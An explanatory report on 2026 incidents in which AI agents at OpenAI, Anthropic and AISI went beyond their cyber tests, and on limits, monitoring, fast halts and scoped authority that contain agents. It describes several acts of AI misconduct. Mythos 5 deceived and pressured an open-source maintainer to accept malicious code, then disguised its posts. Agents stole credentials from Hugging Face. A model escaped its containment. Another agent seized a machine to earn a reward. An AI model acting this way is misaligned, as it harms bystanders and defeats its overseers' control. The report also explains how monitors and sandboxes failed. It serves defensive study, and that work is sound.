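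Anthropic couldn't find a single cause in its training. The biased reasoning did not become more common over the training runs the company examined, and it became rarer when the company added more exercises in good conduct. Checks before release had not revealed how severe the problem was, partly because they had never included a hacking exercise with mixed signs about whether it was real and no permitted solution. METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents over an initial eight weeks, with access to staff and to records from outside the periods when the incidents occurred.

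### AISI and the maintainer who refused

In late July, AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times on two cyber ranges, to compare a new range with an existing one. Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, it had deliberately given the agents open internet access, because a human attacker would have it and the agents needed to download tools. It had not told them to leave outsiders alone.

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents went beyond the test in ten runs and took 19 unsanctioned actions. In the most serious sequence, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. After someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless and considered returning under a new name.

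The agent also sent people files and messages to try to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run its code. One member of the public was suspicious and opened the code only in a secure, isolated environment. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, because people were alert. These people had no part in the test, and one of them was a maintainer. Projects like curl were already struggling to review honest contributions that month.

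The agent acted outside its task between 25 and 28 July. On the morning of the 28th, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving one of its machines through an anonymity network, which hides where internet traffic comes from. The test team started reading the agent's records within minutes and soon found the malicious change. AISI ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. AISI had no monitoring specific to the test, so it might not have noticed until much later if the agent had used an ordinary connection.

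Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions outside the task, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs, and the other five models took none in their 44 runs. These rates are rough because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had left behind.

AISI had also made a mistake in the instructions for some runs, which led the agents to conclude that the challenge couldn't be solved within its limits. The mistake can't fully explain their behavior, since agents also acted out of bounds in some runs where they had everything they needed.

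AISI followed this up with simulations and reported in September that GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. These attacks, like the one Mythos 5 attempted, put malicious code into software that other people will install. In October AISI published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had attempted its attack, and called the behaviour an alignment failure, meaning that the model had acted against its developers' intentions. AISI had been more careful in its first account, stressing that its own choices had partly enabled the behaviour and that it couldn't be sure when the agent understood it was affecting the real world.

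### Set-up errors, or a fault in the models?

There is a good case that people caused the incidents by setting up the tests badly. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. OpenAI gave agents impossible tasks and let them share a server. AISI gave agents internet access without saying what they could use it for. All three had turned off safeguards that customers' agents normally have.

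OpenAI later tested how much its set-up had mattered. When it gave models the standard instructions and surrounding software from its products, their tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall by a factor of more than 100. This preliminary result suggests that the same model can be far less dangerous in ordinary use.

The agents also seem to have had no aim beyond passing their tests. The agent took people's credentials, but Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped write the company's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that it "wasn't trying to break things" and had been fairly cautious as it explored what it could do.

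But set-up errors can't explain why models behaved so differently under the same conditions. Mythos 5 caused most of the trouble at AISI, while five other models caused none. In Anthropic's simulation, it took harmful actions more than twice as often as the newer models. Some agents also had clear instructions. OpenAI had specified which flaw each agent could use, but hundreds still joined the attack on Hugging Face.

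OpenAI also found signs that training had encouraged the behaviour. During one of the training runs behind its internal model, agents increasingly probed their surroundings and shared information through forbidden channels, and some earned rewards for it. One agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the site offered no way to set it. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time directly and received credit for completing the task.

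Errors in the test set-up made it possible for the agents to do harm, and training made some models much more likely to do it. Fixing the tests would have prevented most of the damage in these cases, but it would not make the models safe to use elsewhere, because real networks also contain forgotten connections and exposed passwords, and a real task may have no permitted solution. Newer models aren't reliably better. Anthropic's newer models have done better on its simulation, while GPT-6 Astra did worse than its predecessors on AISI's.

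### Time to notice and time to stop

Detecting a problem quickly helps only if somebody then acts. OpenAI received an alert one day after agents took over its package server, but let the test continue. AISI's alert came up to three days after the first unsanctioned action, but its staff then shut everything down in an hour. Luck helped limit the damage at Hugging Face. Early on 12 July, many of the attacking agents stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that METR identified as the main coordinators, and METR doesn't know why.

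| Case | Permission given | First signal | Detection delay | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Attack a practice target through one named flaw, alone and offline | A team saw forbidden messages and internet access in late May | Two weeks for the first messages; nine days for OpenAI to link its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion | Many runs ended unexpectedly on 12 July; Hugging Face cut access on 13 July; OpenAI began halting the tests on 19 July |
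| Anthropic | Find a flag in a supposedly offline simulation, with no stated limits on targets | A search of old test records | About seven months for the January incident | One model stopped itself; no person stepped in during the runs |
| AISI | Solve a cyber range, with open internet access | An alert about data leaving through an anonymity network | Up to three days | A maintainer refused the code; AISI ended all runs within an hour of the alert |

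## Can limits on pace and a fast stop keep people in charge?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July worked for days before anyone at OpenAI knew what they were doing. Nobody could have approved their actions one at a time, but OpenAI could have limited the number of actions or stopped the agents sooner without anyone having to understand each step.

### What a team can cap

A rate limit needs a program outside the agent's control to enforce it, such as a gateway that all the agent's traffic has to pass through. The team can then choose what to count toward the limit.

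| What the team caps | What this limits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Network requests | How many outside systems the agent can reach, and how often | One request can do serious damage |
| Running time | How long a single run lasts | A later run may pick up where it ended |
| Computing power | How much the agent can search and plan | Better models may need less of it |
| Reports sent to a project | The maintainers' workload | Unsent flaws stay unfixed |
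| Patches released | How often operators must test and install | Users wait for fixes that already exist |

A four-hour time limit would have stopped every run in which GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy, since the fastest took over five hours. But such limits go out of date quickly. A 24-hour limit would have stopped most of GPT-6 Astra's attacks on the same network, while most of its successor's attacks would have finished in time. Agents at OpenAI and AISI also left notes and accounts that other agents found and used, so later runs can build on earlier ones even when each run is capped.

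### Rate multiplied by delay

Suppose an agent starts doing something harmful. If *r* is the rate at which it may act, *d* is the detection delay and *s* is the time needed to stop it once someone has noticed, then:

actions before the halt ≤ *r* × (*d* + *s*)

An agent limited to 10 requests a minute can send at most 600 if someone notices and stops it within an hour, or 158,400 if that takes 11 days. OpenAI's agents found a new way onto the internet on 8 July, and the company began stopping the tests 11 days later, on 19 July.

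Cutting the rate or the delay by the same factor reduces the total number of requests equally, but cutting the rate also slows legitimate work by that factor. At one request a minute, an agent could still make 15,840 requests in 11 days, while 5,000 legitimate requests would take about three and a half days, compared with about eight hours at 10 a minute. Noticing trouble sooner doesn't slow the agent, though somebody has to pay for the monitoring.

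The wording of the limit matters too. Limits of 10 requests a minute and 600 an hour allow the same average rate, but the hourly limit lets an agent send all 600 in the first minute. If the counter resets on the hour, the agent can send 600 just before the reset and another 600 just after. A separate limit for each agent also does little to restrict the total when there are many agents. At 10 requests a minute each, the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face could have sent 420,000 requests in an hour.

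Even a cap on their combined rate might not have helped much. Hugging Face recorded about 17,600 actions over two and a half days, or roughly five a minute, though it had first described "tens of thousands of automated actions" (Fortune, 2026). A cap of 10 a minute would have allowed 36,000 in that time. It would have slowed the busiest periods, and one action may involve several requests, but much of the attack could still have gone ahead.

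Limits on pace work best against harm that takes many steps. If an attack needs 3,000 requests, it takes five hours at 10 a minute, and a team that can stop the agent within an hour will interrupt it at most a fifth of the way through. A limit hardly helps when a single action does the damage. Mythos 5 had to publish its malicious package only once for 15 outside systems to install it. A slow agent may also be harder to notice, because many security tools look for sudden bursts of activity, so lowering *r* may make *d* longer.

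### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

After the July attack, OpenAI stopped research runs on its most advanced models that could execute code or reach the internet, and checked each kind of work before letting it restart. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results, on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI announced these measures on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and said its largest planned run was still on hold. It also slowed down because it had early evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might reach "Critical", the top level of hacking ability in its safety framework.

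In the announcement, OpenAI also set a target of issuing an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting something worrying. After the most serious alerts, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

Those targets add up to an hour, but the hour starts only when the monitoring detects something, and meeting them depends on the stop working. On 20 September, an internal research model reached the internet from a training environment that was supposed to prevent it. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another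 two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

Here is what each delay would mean under the hypothetical limit of 10 requests a minute:

| Case | Time until the halt | Most requests possible |
|---|---|---|
| September, if a 35-second halt had followed the acknowledgement | 18 minutes 35 seconds | 186 |
| OpenAI's August targets | 1 hour | 600 |
| September, as it happened | About 2 hours 48 minutes | About 1,680 |
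| July, from renewed internet access to the first halts | 11 days | 158,400 |

In July, most of the delay came before OpenAI understood what was happening. In September, the company noticed quickly, and about nine-tenths of the delay was the time it took to stop the activity.

OpenAI then suspended training, evaluation and all tool use for its most capable models. It abandoned the training run that had produced the model involved and planned a new one. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the company had also held back GPT-6.1 Astra. That model had become more persistent in completing tasks, but OpenAI's head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar".

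OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced this on 23 October and said it had tightened security and barred internet access.

A pause gives people time, but its value depends on what they change before they restart. OpenAI strengthened its research environments during the August pause, and a model still got out a month later. Barring live internet access is a bigger change because it removes a route instead of relying on someone to notice an agent using it. But it also makes some research harder, and a security team that tests live systems can't work under that restriction.

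### The 35-second halt

In November, OpenAI described a central system for stopping research jobs. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

The Chinese news site 凤凰网 explains how the system works in *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026). A monitoring model examines what the working model writes and does and, depending on the risk, raises an alert or pauses the job directly. To stop a job, the monitoring model sends the job's identifier to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the working model, the software that runs that model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request if it doesn't. The stop can be delayed by up to 35 seconds because that software briefly relies on a stored copy of the permissions. OpenAI is trying to remove the delay.

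If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software rejects all requests until Control Room is working again. A failure should therefore stop the work, unlike in September, when a failed shutdown left the run going. Control Room covers all research jobs on OpenAI's most advanced models, while the company's public services have separate arrangements.

Some stops no longer need a person to trigger them. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that an OpenAI job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. People decided in advance that the model should never do this, so nobody has to debate whether to stop the job when it happens.

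For everything else, the 35 seconds start only after someone or something decides to stop the job. A faster halt would have made no difference in June, because staff saw the alert and chose to continue. Stopping the model's output also doesn't undo what it has already done. A program an agent started on another machine can keep running, and anyone who received a stolen password still has it.

### What share trading learned

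Stockbrokers faced a similar problem when programs began placing orders faster than traders could follow. Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, put new software on only seven of its eight order-handling servers. On 1 August 2012, the eighth started running old code, which kept sending orders because it didn't register that earlier ones had gone through. While handling 212 customer orders, Knight made more than four million trades in about 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.

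That is about $10 million a minute, so even a 35-second halt would have cost around $6 million. Knight had no quick way to halt. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets, found that staff made the problem worse by removing the new software from the seven servers where it was working. It also found that 97 automatic emails had pointed to the fault before the market opened, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them.

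The SEC's market access rule requires brokers to check orders automatically before they reach an exchange. The checks must reject orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, and orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size or because they repeat earlier ones. The broker must control the checks itself rather than leave them to the customer whose program sends the orders.

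This rule was already in force when Knight failed, and the company later paid $12 million to settle the SEC's case. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to any system that could block orders. A written limit that no machine enforces makes people think they have more control than they do.

The most useful part of the rule for AI agents is that a machine checks each action against a limit before the action takes effect, and the program requesting the action can't change the limit. Nobody has to notice a problem or press a button, so the delay in the formula almost disappears for whatever the limit covers.

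An agent's actions are harder to measure than share trading. Every share order has a size and usually a price, so a broker can add up its exposure in dollars. Counting an agent's network requests would treat one that loads a web page the same as one that deletes a database. Mistaken trades are also easier to repair than a leak, which nobody can reverse. Exchanges cancelled some of the trades on the day Knight failed, and Knight could sell the shares it was left with, at a loss.

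Unlike OpenAI's agents, Knight's faulty program wasn't looking for a way around its limits. The SEC can also enforce its rule because orders to American exchanges go through brokers it regulates, whereas an attacker can run an open-weight model on a private computer without going through any intermediary.

### Limits that protect other people

Some customs for automated work exist to protect strangers. Researchers who scan the whole internet, for example to count computers running outdated software, send a small message to every public address and can't ask billions of owners for permission first. Durumeric, Wustrow and Halderman, who published the scanning tool ZMap in 2013, could scan the older and more widely used part of the address system in under 45 minutes from one computer. They sent the messages in random order, so despite the enormous total rate, a small network with 256 addresses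 received only about one every ten seconds.

They also recommended that researchers explain their scans on a public web page, scan no more often than necessary and let anyone opt out. They ran about 200 scans in a year, heard from 145 recipients and excluded 0.11% of public addresses on request.

A security team could apply much of this to an agent that tests live systems, by capping requests to each target, identifying the agent openly and giving owners a way to make it stop. But relying on owners to opt out is acceptable only when the first contact is harmless, as when a scanner sends a single message. An agent that tries an exploit may do damage before the owner can object, so it needs permission first.

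Bug-bounty platforms limit how many reports people send. On HackerOne, a project can require a minimum score based on how a person's earlier reports turned out, and people below it can send only a few trial reports. Accurate finders can therefore send more. Agents could be limited the same way, with operators earning a higher limit as maintainers confirm their agents' findings. This would work only if the platform counted all reports from one operator together, since opening another account is easy. Many bounty programmes also cap how fast automated tools may send requests to their websites. Curl went further than these caps with a month-long pause in July.

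The maintainers who asked Anthropic to slow down wanted more time to design patches. High- or critical-severity flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, and Anthropic acknowledged in May that even its "relatively slow pace of disclosures" was adding to an overloaded system.

Reporting flaws more slowly does not have to delay fixes. Suppose an agent finds ten serious flaws in the thumbnail library, whose two maintainers can work on two at a time and need two weeks for each. The last patches will be ready after ten weeks whether the security team sends all ten flaws at once or two every two weeks.

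Whether pacing reports helps depends on the disclosure deadline. Under the usual 90 days, the maintainers finish in time whether the reports are paced or sent all at once. Under Anthropic's coming 30-day limit for serious flaws, if the team sends all ten reports at once, only four flaws have patches by the deadline, and the details of the other six become public without one unless the team grants more time. If the team paces the reports, every flaw has a patch two weeks after the maintainers hear about it. As deadlines get shorter, finders who care about users will have more reason to pace their reports.

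Pacing also has drawbacks. The maintainers don't hear about the last two flaws for eight weeks, so they can't decide to fix those first. The finder sets the order, often using a model's severity ratings, which maintainers frequently reject. The finder also has to keep a list of unfixed flaws that attackers would want to steal. Anthropic's backlog has tens of thousands of candidate flaws, most of them unconfirmed.

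### The case for going faster

Attackers don't observe any of these limits, so if defenders slow down, attackers will find a larger share of the flaws first. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI can give defenders an advantage that may not last. OpenAI wants governments to help get advanced AI to defenders during this period. On that view, defenders lose some of the advantage each week that a known flaw waits in a queue.

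How much a delay wastes depends on how often someone else finds the same flaw. In 2017, before AI agents, Ablon and Bogart estimated in a RAND Corporation study that outsiders discovered 5.7% of a stock of zero-days within a year. The same year, Herr, Schneier and Morris put the figure at 15 to 20% for a different set of flaws. At 20% a year, a flaw that waits eight weeks has about a 3% chance of being rediscovered. If agents have made rediscovery ten times as fast, the chance is close to 30%. Anthropic hasn't published the rate it now sees, so it's hard to know which number to plan for. Some of those who rediscover a flaw will be other defenders.

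Waiting is riskier if clues about a flaw are already public. Coordinated disclosure relies on an embargo, an agreement to keep quiet about a flaw until a fix is ready. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports that Anil Madhavapeddy, a computer scientist at Cambridge, argues that agents can turn such clues into a working exploit, which makes embargoes less effective. He wants projects to patch and release faster.

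Open-source projects find it hard to avoid leaving such clues. A fix often appears in the public code before the release that contains it. Maintainers could once give the fix a dull description and hope nobody looked closely, but an agent can read every change to thousands of projects. Even an unusually early release, like curl's in October, suggests there is a vulnerability worth finding.

Once a fix is visible, holding it for the next scheduled release mostly helps attackers, which is a strong argument against capping the release of finished patches. Hospital technicians may still prefer one monthly update to ten separate ones, since they have to test each one, but they can choose to batch them if the patches are available.

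The argument is weaker against limiting how fast reports are sent. A report doesn't protect anyone until users install the resulting patch. If the maintainers are already working at full capacity, another report won't get any flaw fixed sooner, and it will increase the number of people and computers that hold the details. But if a flaw is much worse than those already in the queue, or attackers are already using it, the finder should report it immediately, whatever the limit.

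The agent can still search at full speed on a private copy of the software, where its mistakes affect nobody else, and discard false alarms and duplicates before a maintainer sees them. The limits should apply where its work reaches other people's systems or takes up their time.

Raising the maintainers' capacity would help more than any limit. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, a product that scans companies' own code and suggests fixes, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. By then, Anthropic knew of only 97 patches for the flaws it had reported to open-source projects. It attributes the difference largely to companies fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and go through coordinated disclosure.

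## Can an agent's authority be fixed in advance?

Unlike a rate limit, permission fixed in advance can depend on what an action does and whom it affects. Companies have given human hackers this kind of limited authority for decades.

### Rules of engagement

In a penetration test, a company pays outsiders to attack its systems and report the weak points. Without the owner's permission, the same acts would be crimes in most countries, so the company and the testers first sign written rules of engagement. These rules let testers carry out the agreed activities without asking for permission each time, according to the *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (2008) from NIST, the American standards agency. NIST's template covers the systems to test, the hours of testing, whom to call and when the testers must stop.

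An organisation that runs a bug bounty publishes its scope, usually as a list of websites and products that people may test and methods they may not use. Agents already work under such scopes. In 2025 the security company XBOW reached first place in HackerOne's American ranking with an autonomous agent. XBOW first had to turn the bounty programmes' rules into a form that software could check, using both language models and manual work. Its staff also reviewed the findings before sending them.

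Human testers who break the rules can lose their contract or face prosecution. Nobody can threaten an agent with either, so its limits have to stop it even when it ignores them.

### A scope for a web shop

In another invented example, an online furniture shop hires a security firm, and the firm wants to use an agent. They might agree on this scope:

| Part | What the shop and the firm agree |
|---|---|
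| Targets | A full copy of the shop with invented customers, and the public website, each listed by its exact address |
| Actions | On the copy, anything; on the public site, reading pages and confirming flaws without changing data or opening real customers' records |
| Credentials | Two test accounts, with logins that expire after an hour |
| Network destinations | The copy, the public site and the service that runs the model |
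| Period | Five nights, from 22:00 to 06:00 |
| When stuck or unsure | Report that it found nothing, or ask the shop's duty engineer |

The shop lists exact addresses because an agent may confuse two similar names, as Claude Opus 4.7 did in Anthropic's test.

Permission to take one action shouldn't let an agent take others. Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) report in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that someone asked an early version of Mythos Preview to end one evaluation job and it ended others too. A credential that worked only for that job would have prevented this.

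Security teams can also choose how independently an agent performs each kind of action. Some use levels adapted from those for driverless cars. A person does all the work at the lowest level, and the agent only advises at the second. It acts with approval for each step at the third level and alone within set limits at the fourth. At the top level, people only audit its work afterwards. An agent that handles suspicious email might read messages at the top level but need approval to delete one. The team can safely give it more freedom if it instead moves messages to a folder from which staff can restore them. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens similarly proposed in 2000 that designers choose a level of automation separately for gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting.

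Credentials that expire quickly limit what anyone can do with them if they are stolen. If a login that expires after an hour leaks at a random moment, it works for another 30 minutes on average, while a seven-day key works for another three and a half days. By comparison, OpenAI's agents took less than 13 hours to spread through Hugging Face's systems.

A gateway can enforce the list of allowed network destinations, but each one is a possible way out, as OpenAI's package server was.

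If an agent's permission has an end date, somebody has to decide whether to renew it. Verma and Tkeshelashvili argue for regular reauthorisation because tests before release miss so much. Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview for 24 hours before its staff used it more widely as an agent, but the most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards.

The agent also needs to be allowed to fail. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to confirm that every challenge has a solution, because agents that can't finish a task often look for a way around it. Nobody can confirm that a real shop has a serious flaw to find, so the firm has to accept "nothing found" as a finished job.

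Here is how the scope would apply to six things the agent might try:

| Action | Decision | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Build an exploit and run it on the copy | Allowed | The gateway lets traffic through to the copy |
| Load product pages on the public site | Allowed | The gateway lets the traffic through, up to a rate limit |
| Open a real customer's order on the public site to prove a flaw | Refused | Only the agent's instructions |
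| Test the outside company that handles the shop's card payments | Refused | The gateway blocks the address |
| Log in to the public site with an administrator's password found in the copy | Referred to the duty engineer | The site rejects administrator logins from the agent until the engineer agrees |
| Follow a connection from the copy to the warehouse's stock system | Referred to the duty engineer | The gateway blocks the address until the engineer adds it |

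The engineer has two requests to consider and can spend several minutes on each.

The ban on opening real customers' orders is the weakest part of this scope because the gateway can detect that a request goes to the public site, but not whose order it would open. The shop could solve this by letting the agent prove flaws only on the copy, where every customer is invented, but it would then miss some flaws that exist only on the public site, such as a wrong setting that nobody reproduced in the copy.

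### When the boundary exists only in the instructions

An agent's scope can be stated, which works only if the model follows it, or enforced by the surrounding system whatever the model does. The stated and enforced scopes didn't match in the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July, because the prompts described the network as closed when it was open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that one model that couldn't reach its fictional target scanned about 9,000 others on the real internet.

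Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on one layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment. It now wants every prompt to list the targets, permitted actions and network boundaries, and to phrase them as instructions. For example, "You do not have internet access" becomes "You should not access the internet". The new wording still applies if the connection is open by mistake, whereas the old wording would be false and the model would have to guess what its developers wanted.

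Clearer instructions won't be enough for every model. Mythos 5 mostly carried on despite stronger hints that its targets were real, and hundreds of OpenAI's agents ignored instructions that were already clear.

All three organisations have therefore changed what their test agents can reach. Anthropic's default is now a sandbox that can connect only to the model itself, with the keys for that connection kept outside the sandbox. Testers must check this set-up before every evaluation. They should also have the model look for ways out of the sandbox, under close supervision and with instructions to stop and report if it finds one. In Anthropic's own tests, a classifier now blocks escape attempts before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. The company asks outside organisations to take the same precautions when they test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards.

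OpenAI now requires stronger sandboxes for code that models write. It has also removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced the number of always-active permissions. It designed the new network controls so that taking over one program or service isn't enough to reach the internet or OpenAI's other networks. These changes didn't prevent the escape in September, after which the company barred all live internet access from its most advanced training.

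AISI hasn't gone that far, because it wants its cyber ranges to stay realistic. It is adding the same kind of fine-grained network controls to the ranges that its other evaluations already had. Its staff must now justify internet access, which they used to grant by default.

Ordinary products need several boundaries at once. Anthropic says that in Claude for Government, commands and code written by the model run inside a virtual machine, but the tools for opening files and fetching web pages run outside it. Those tools need their own limits, such as approval prompts, rules set by an administrator and a list of permitted network destinations. A customer told only that the agent runs "in a sandbox" could easily miss that some of its tools run outside it.

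### How agents have done inside fixed limits

The seven finalist systems in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge worked within fixed limits and without human help. Their failures mostly wasted effort, and they couldn't damage anyone's real software because they worked on copies the organisers supplied. But the contest gave the systems little reason to look for help elsewhere, unlike the impossible tasks that OpenAI set.

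AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* offers a better comparison. For two weeks AISI used several models to attack a staging copy of its own research platform, which was completely separate from the one its researchers use and held no real data. The agents started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach information that such a researcher shouldn't see. In one arrangement the agent worked alone, and in another a security researcher reviewed and approved each action. Agents in both arrangements found the same serious mistake in the platform's settings, although exploiting it took five steps, and one model found it for less than £150.

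On an isolated copy, then, finding the most important flaw didn't require approval of each action. AISI also had models only read the source code. This method was the easiest to set up but took the most staff time, because experienced engineers had to review many exaggerated reports. One basic commercial alert system flagged none of the autonomous agent's actions. If AISI had run the agent on its live platform and relied on that system, it could have failed to notice the agent straying.

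The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a British trial with much narrower authority. Teams from nine government organisations spent a month using models to scan code that the government had already published. They produced 407 findings for £13,000, or about £32 each, although staff already knew about some of the weaknesses. Models did best when each had a small, well-defined job, such as checking another model's finding. People still reviewed anything important. The trial is good evidence that models can be useful within a narrow scope, but it hardly tests whether an agent will respect its limits, because reading public code harms nobody.

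*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), by Lin, Jones and colleagues, is the main comparison on live networks. They had ten professional testers and several agents search a university network of about 8,000 computers. Their own agent, ARTEMIS, came second overall with nine valid vulnerabilities, and 82% of its reports were correct. Some versions of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour to run, against about $60 for a professional. The agents raised more false alarms than the professionals and had trouble with programs that need a graphical interface. The university's IT staff knew about the test and allowed actions they would normally have stopped, so the study shows what an agent can achieve with the owner's cooperation. It covers only one network and models that are now old.

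How often agents leave their scope depends heavily on the set-up. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 test runs in which a model could have obtained internet access, and found six in which the model broke into real organisations, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic later found another incident. At AISI, where every agent had open internet access, agents went beyond the test in ten of 122 runs, or one in 12. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because AISI also counted less serious actions and many of Anthropic's runs may have been properly sealed. But the size of the gap suggests an open connection matters a great deal.

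### Choosing who may use the model

Whoever runs an agent sets its scope, so AI developers also try to prevent misuse by limiting who can use their strongest models for hacking.

Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview to about 50 partners through Project Glasswing. In May 2026 it explained that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to release such a model to the public. It later invited about 150 more organisations. Access now differs mainly in the safeguards applied. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos 5.2 and the publicly available Claude Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable blocks or limits risky work, while vetted organisations can use Mythos with fewer restrictions.

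OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains why filtering requests isn't enough. A maintainer and an attacker who has downloaded someone else's code could both write "Find vulnerabilities in my code", so OpenAI also checks who is asking.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers. Individuals can apply only for the lowest, Defense Access, which according to Anthropic covers work such as analysing malware and confirming reported flaws. Penetration testing requires Red Team Access, which is for organisations. For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews each new applicant with the US government. Approval covers an organisation's own code and systems, and a firm that wants to work on customers' systems must apply separately. The furniture shop's security firm would therefore need approval from both the shop and Anthropic.

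OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two tiers. The difference between them is large, as OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) shows with a set of requests for advanced attack work:

| Access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Individuals can apply for Blue but not for Red. OpenAI permits testing only on systems that users own or have explicit permission to test. It can verify a user's identity, but it has no simple way to find out who owns every computer an agent contacts. The rule about targets is therefore mostly a stated scope, this time for the customer to follow, and OpenAI backs it with monitoring and legal declarations. It also advises customers to enforce their own limits with permission profiles, which restrict what an agent can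 do.

People without approval can still gain access to a restricted model. OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model*, an AI-generated summary of news reports, records that unauthorised users reached the model through an outside contractor. EM360Tech reports that Anthropic told CBS News it was investigating claims of access through a supplier's systems. These accounts don't establish what the users did with the model. Every approved organisation has staff, contractors and passwords that an attacker could target. Anthropic and OpenAI now require stronger logins. OpenAI requires individual users to have a physical security key. In its Defense Access tier, Anthropic makes API keys, the codes that programs use to reach its models, expire every seven days, and it will stop accepting them after 15 December.

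Open-weight models also limit how long any restriction can help. If they trail the leading models by four to seven months, the head start that Glasswing's partners got in April would have run out between August and November. In November, most of the flaws Anthropic had reported to open-source projects still had no known patch. The head start may have lasted longer, since Kimi K3 still trailed the leading American models. Even so, the delay is short compared with the time maintainers need.

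The programmes also give AI companies power over their customers' security. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that the two companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools. Many legitimate defenders have had requests refused, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that when OpenAI first gave a small group full use of Astra's hacking abilities, it declined to name the organisations. OpenAI had earlier written in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it isn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". OpenAI wants to rely on objective criteria and automatic identity checks, but someone still has to choose the criteria. Anthropic, for example, is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military,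 intelligence or police customers, and it considers whether a government could force an applicant to hand over its access.

Exclusion may hinder defenders less than it seems when they are looking for flaws. The British government trial found that many models scanned code about equally well if people organised the work properly. Exclusion matters more when defenders need to build an exploit to confirm how serious a flaw is. A volunteer maintainer can't get Red Team Access as an individual, so the two people who maintain the thumbnail library would have to rely on somebody else's exploit or do without one.

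### Whose system is it?

The furniture shop probably runs on rented cloud servers, uses another company for payments and builds its site from open-source packages. It can't give permission to attack things that belong to others. Some owners of shared systems have published general rules for testing them. Amazon, for instance, lets cloud customers test many of the services they rent without asking first but forbids attempts to overload them.

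Listing targets doesn't help when an action spreads through a shared service. Mythos 5 never chose the systems that installed its malicious package from a public repository. Agents often need to download packages from these repositories, so a better rule would allow downloads and block uploads. The gateway would then have to check what each request does as well as where it goes.

People also get ownership wrong. In 2019 Iowa's court administration hired two testers from the security company Coalfire to try to get into a courthouse at night. The testers carried a letter of authorisation, but the county owned the building, and its sheriff arrested them. Prosecutors dropped the charges months later. The testers could show the sheriff their letter and explain themselves, but an agent may never meet anyone who disputes its permission. During AISI's July tests, Mythos 5 wrote that the code-hosting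 site GitHub was probably real but still seems to have concluded that the developers there were part of the exercise, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

Some useful work also needs very wide access. An agent that hunts for intruders inside a company may have to read everyone's email and disconnect any computer at short notice. The company can limit how long the permission lasts and require approval for actions on the most important machines, but waiting for each approval gives an intruder more time. The agent may also do harm while staying within its authority, for example by cutting off the furniture shop's order system on a busy Saturday because of a false alarm.

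## What can monitoring and later audit catch?

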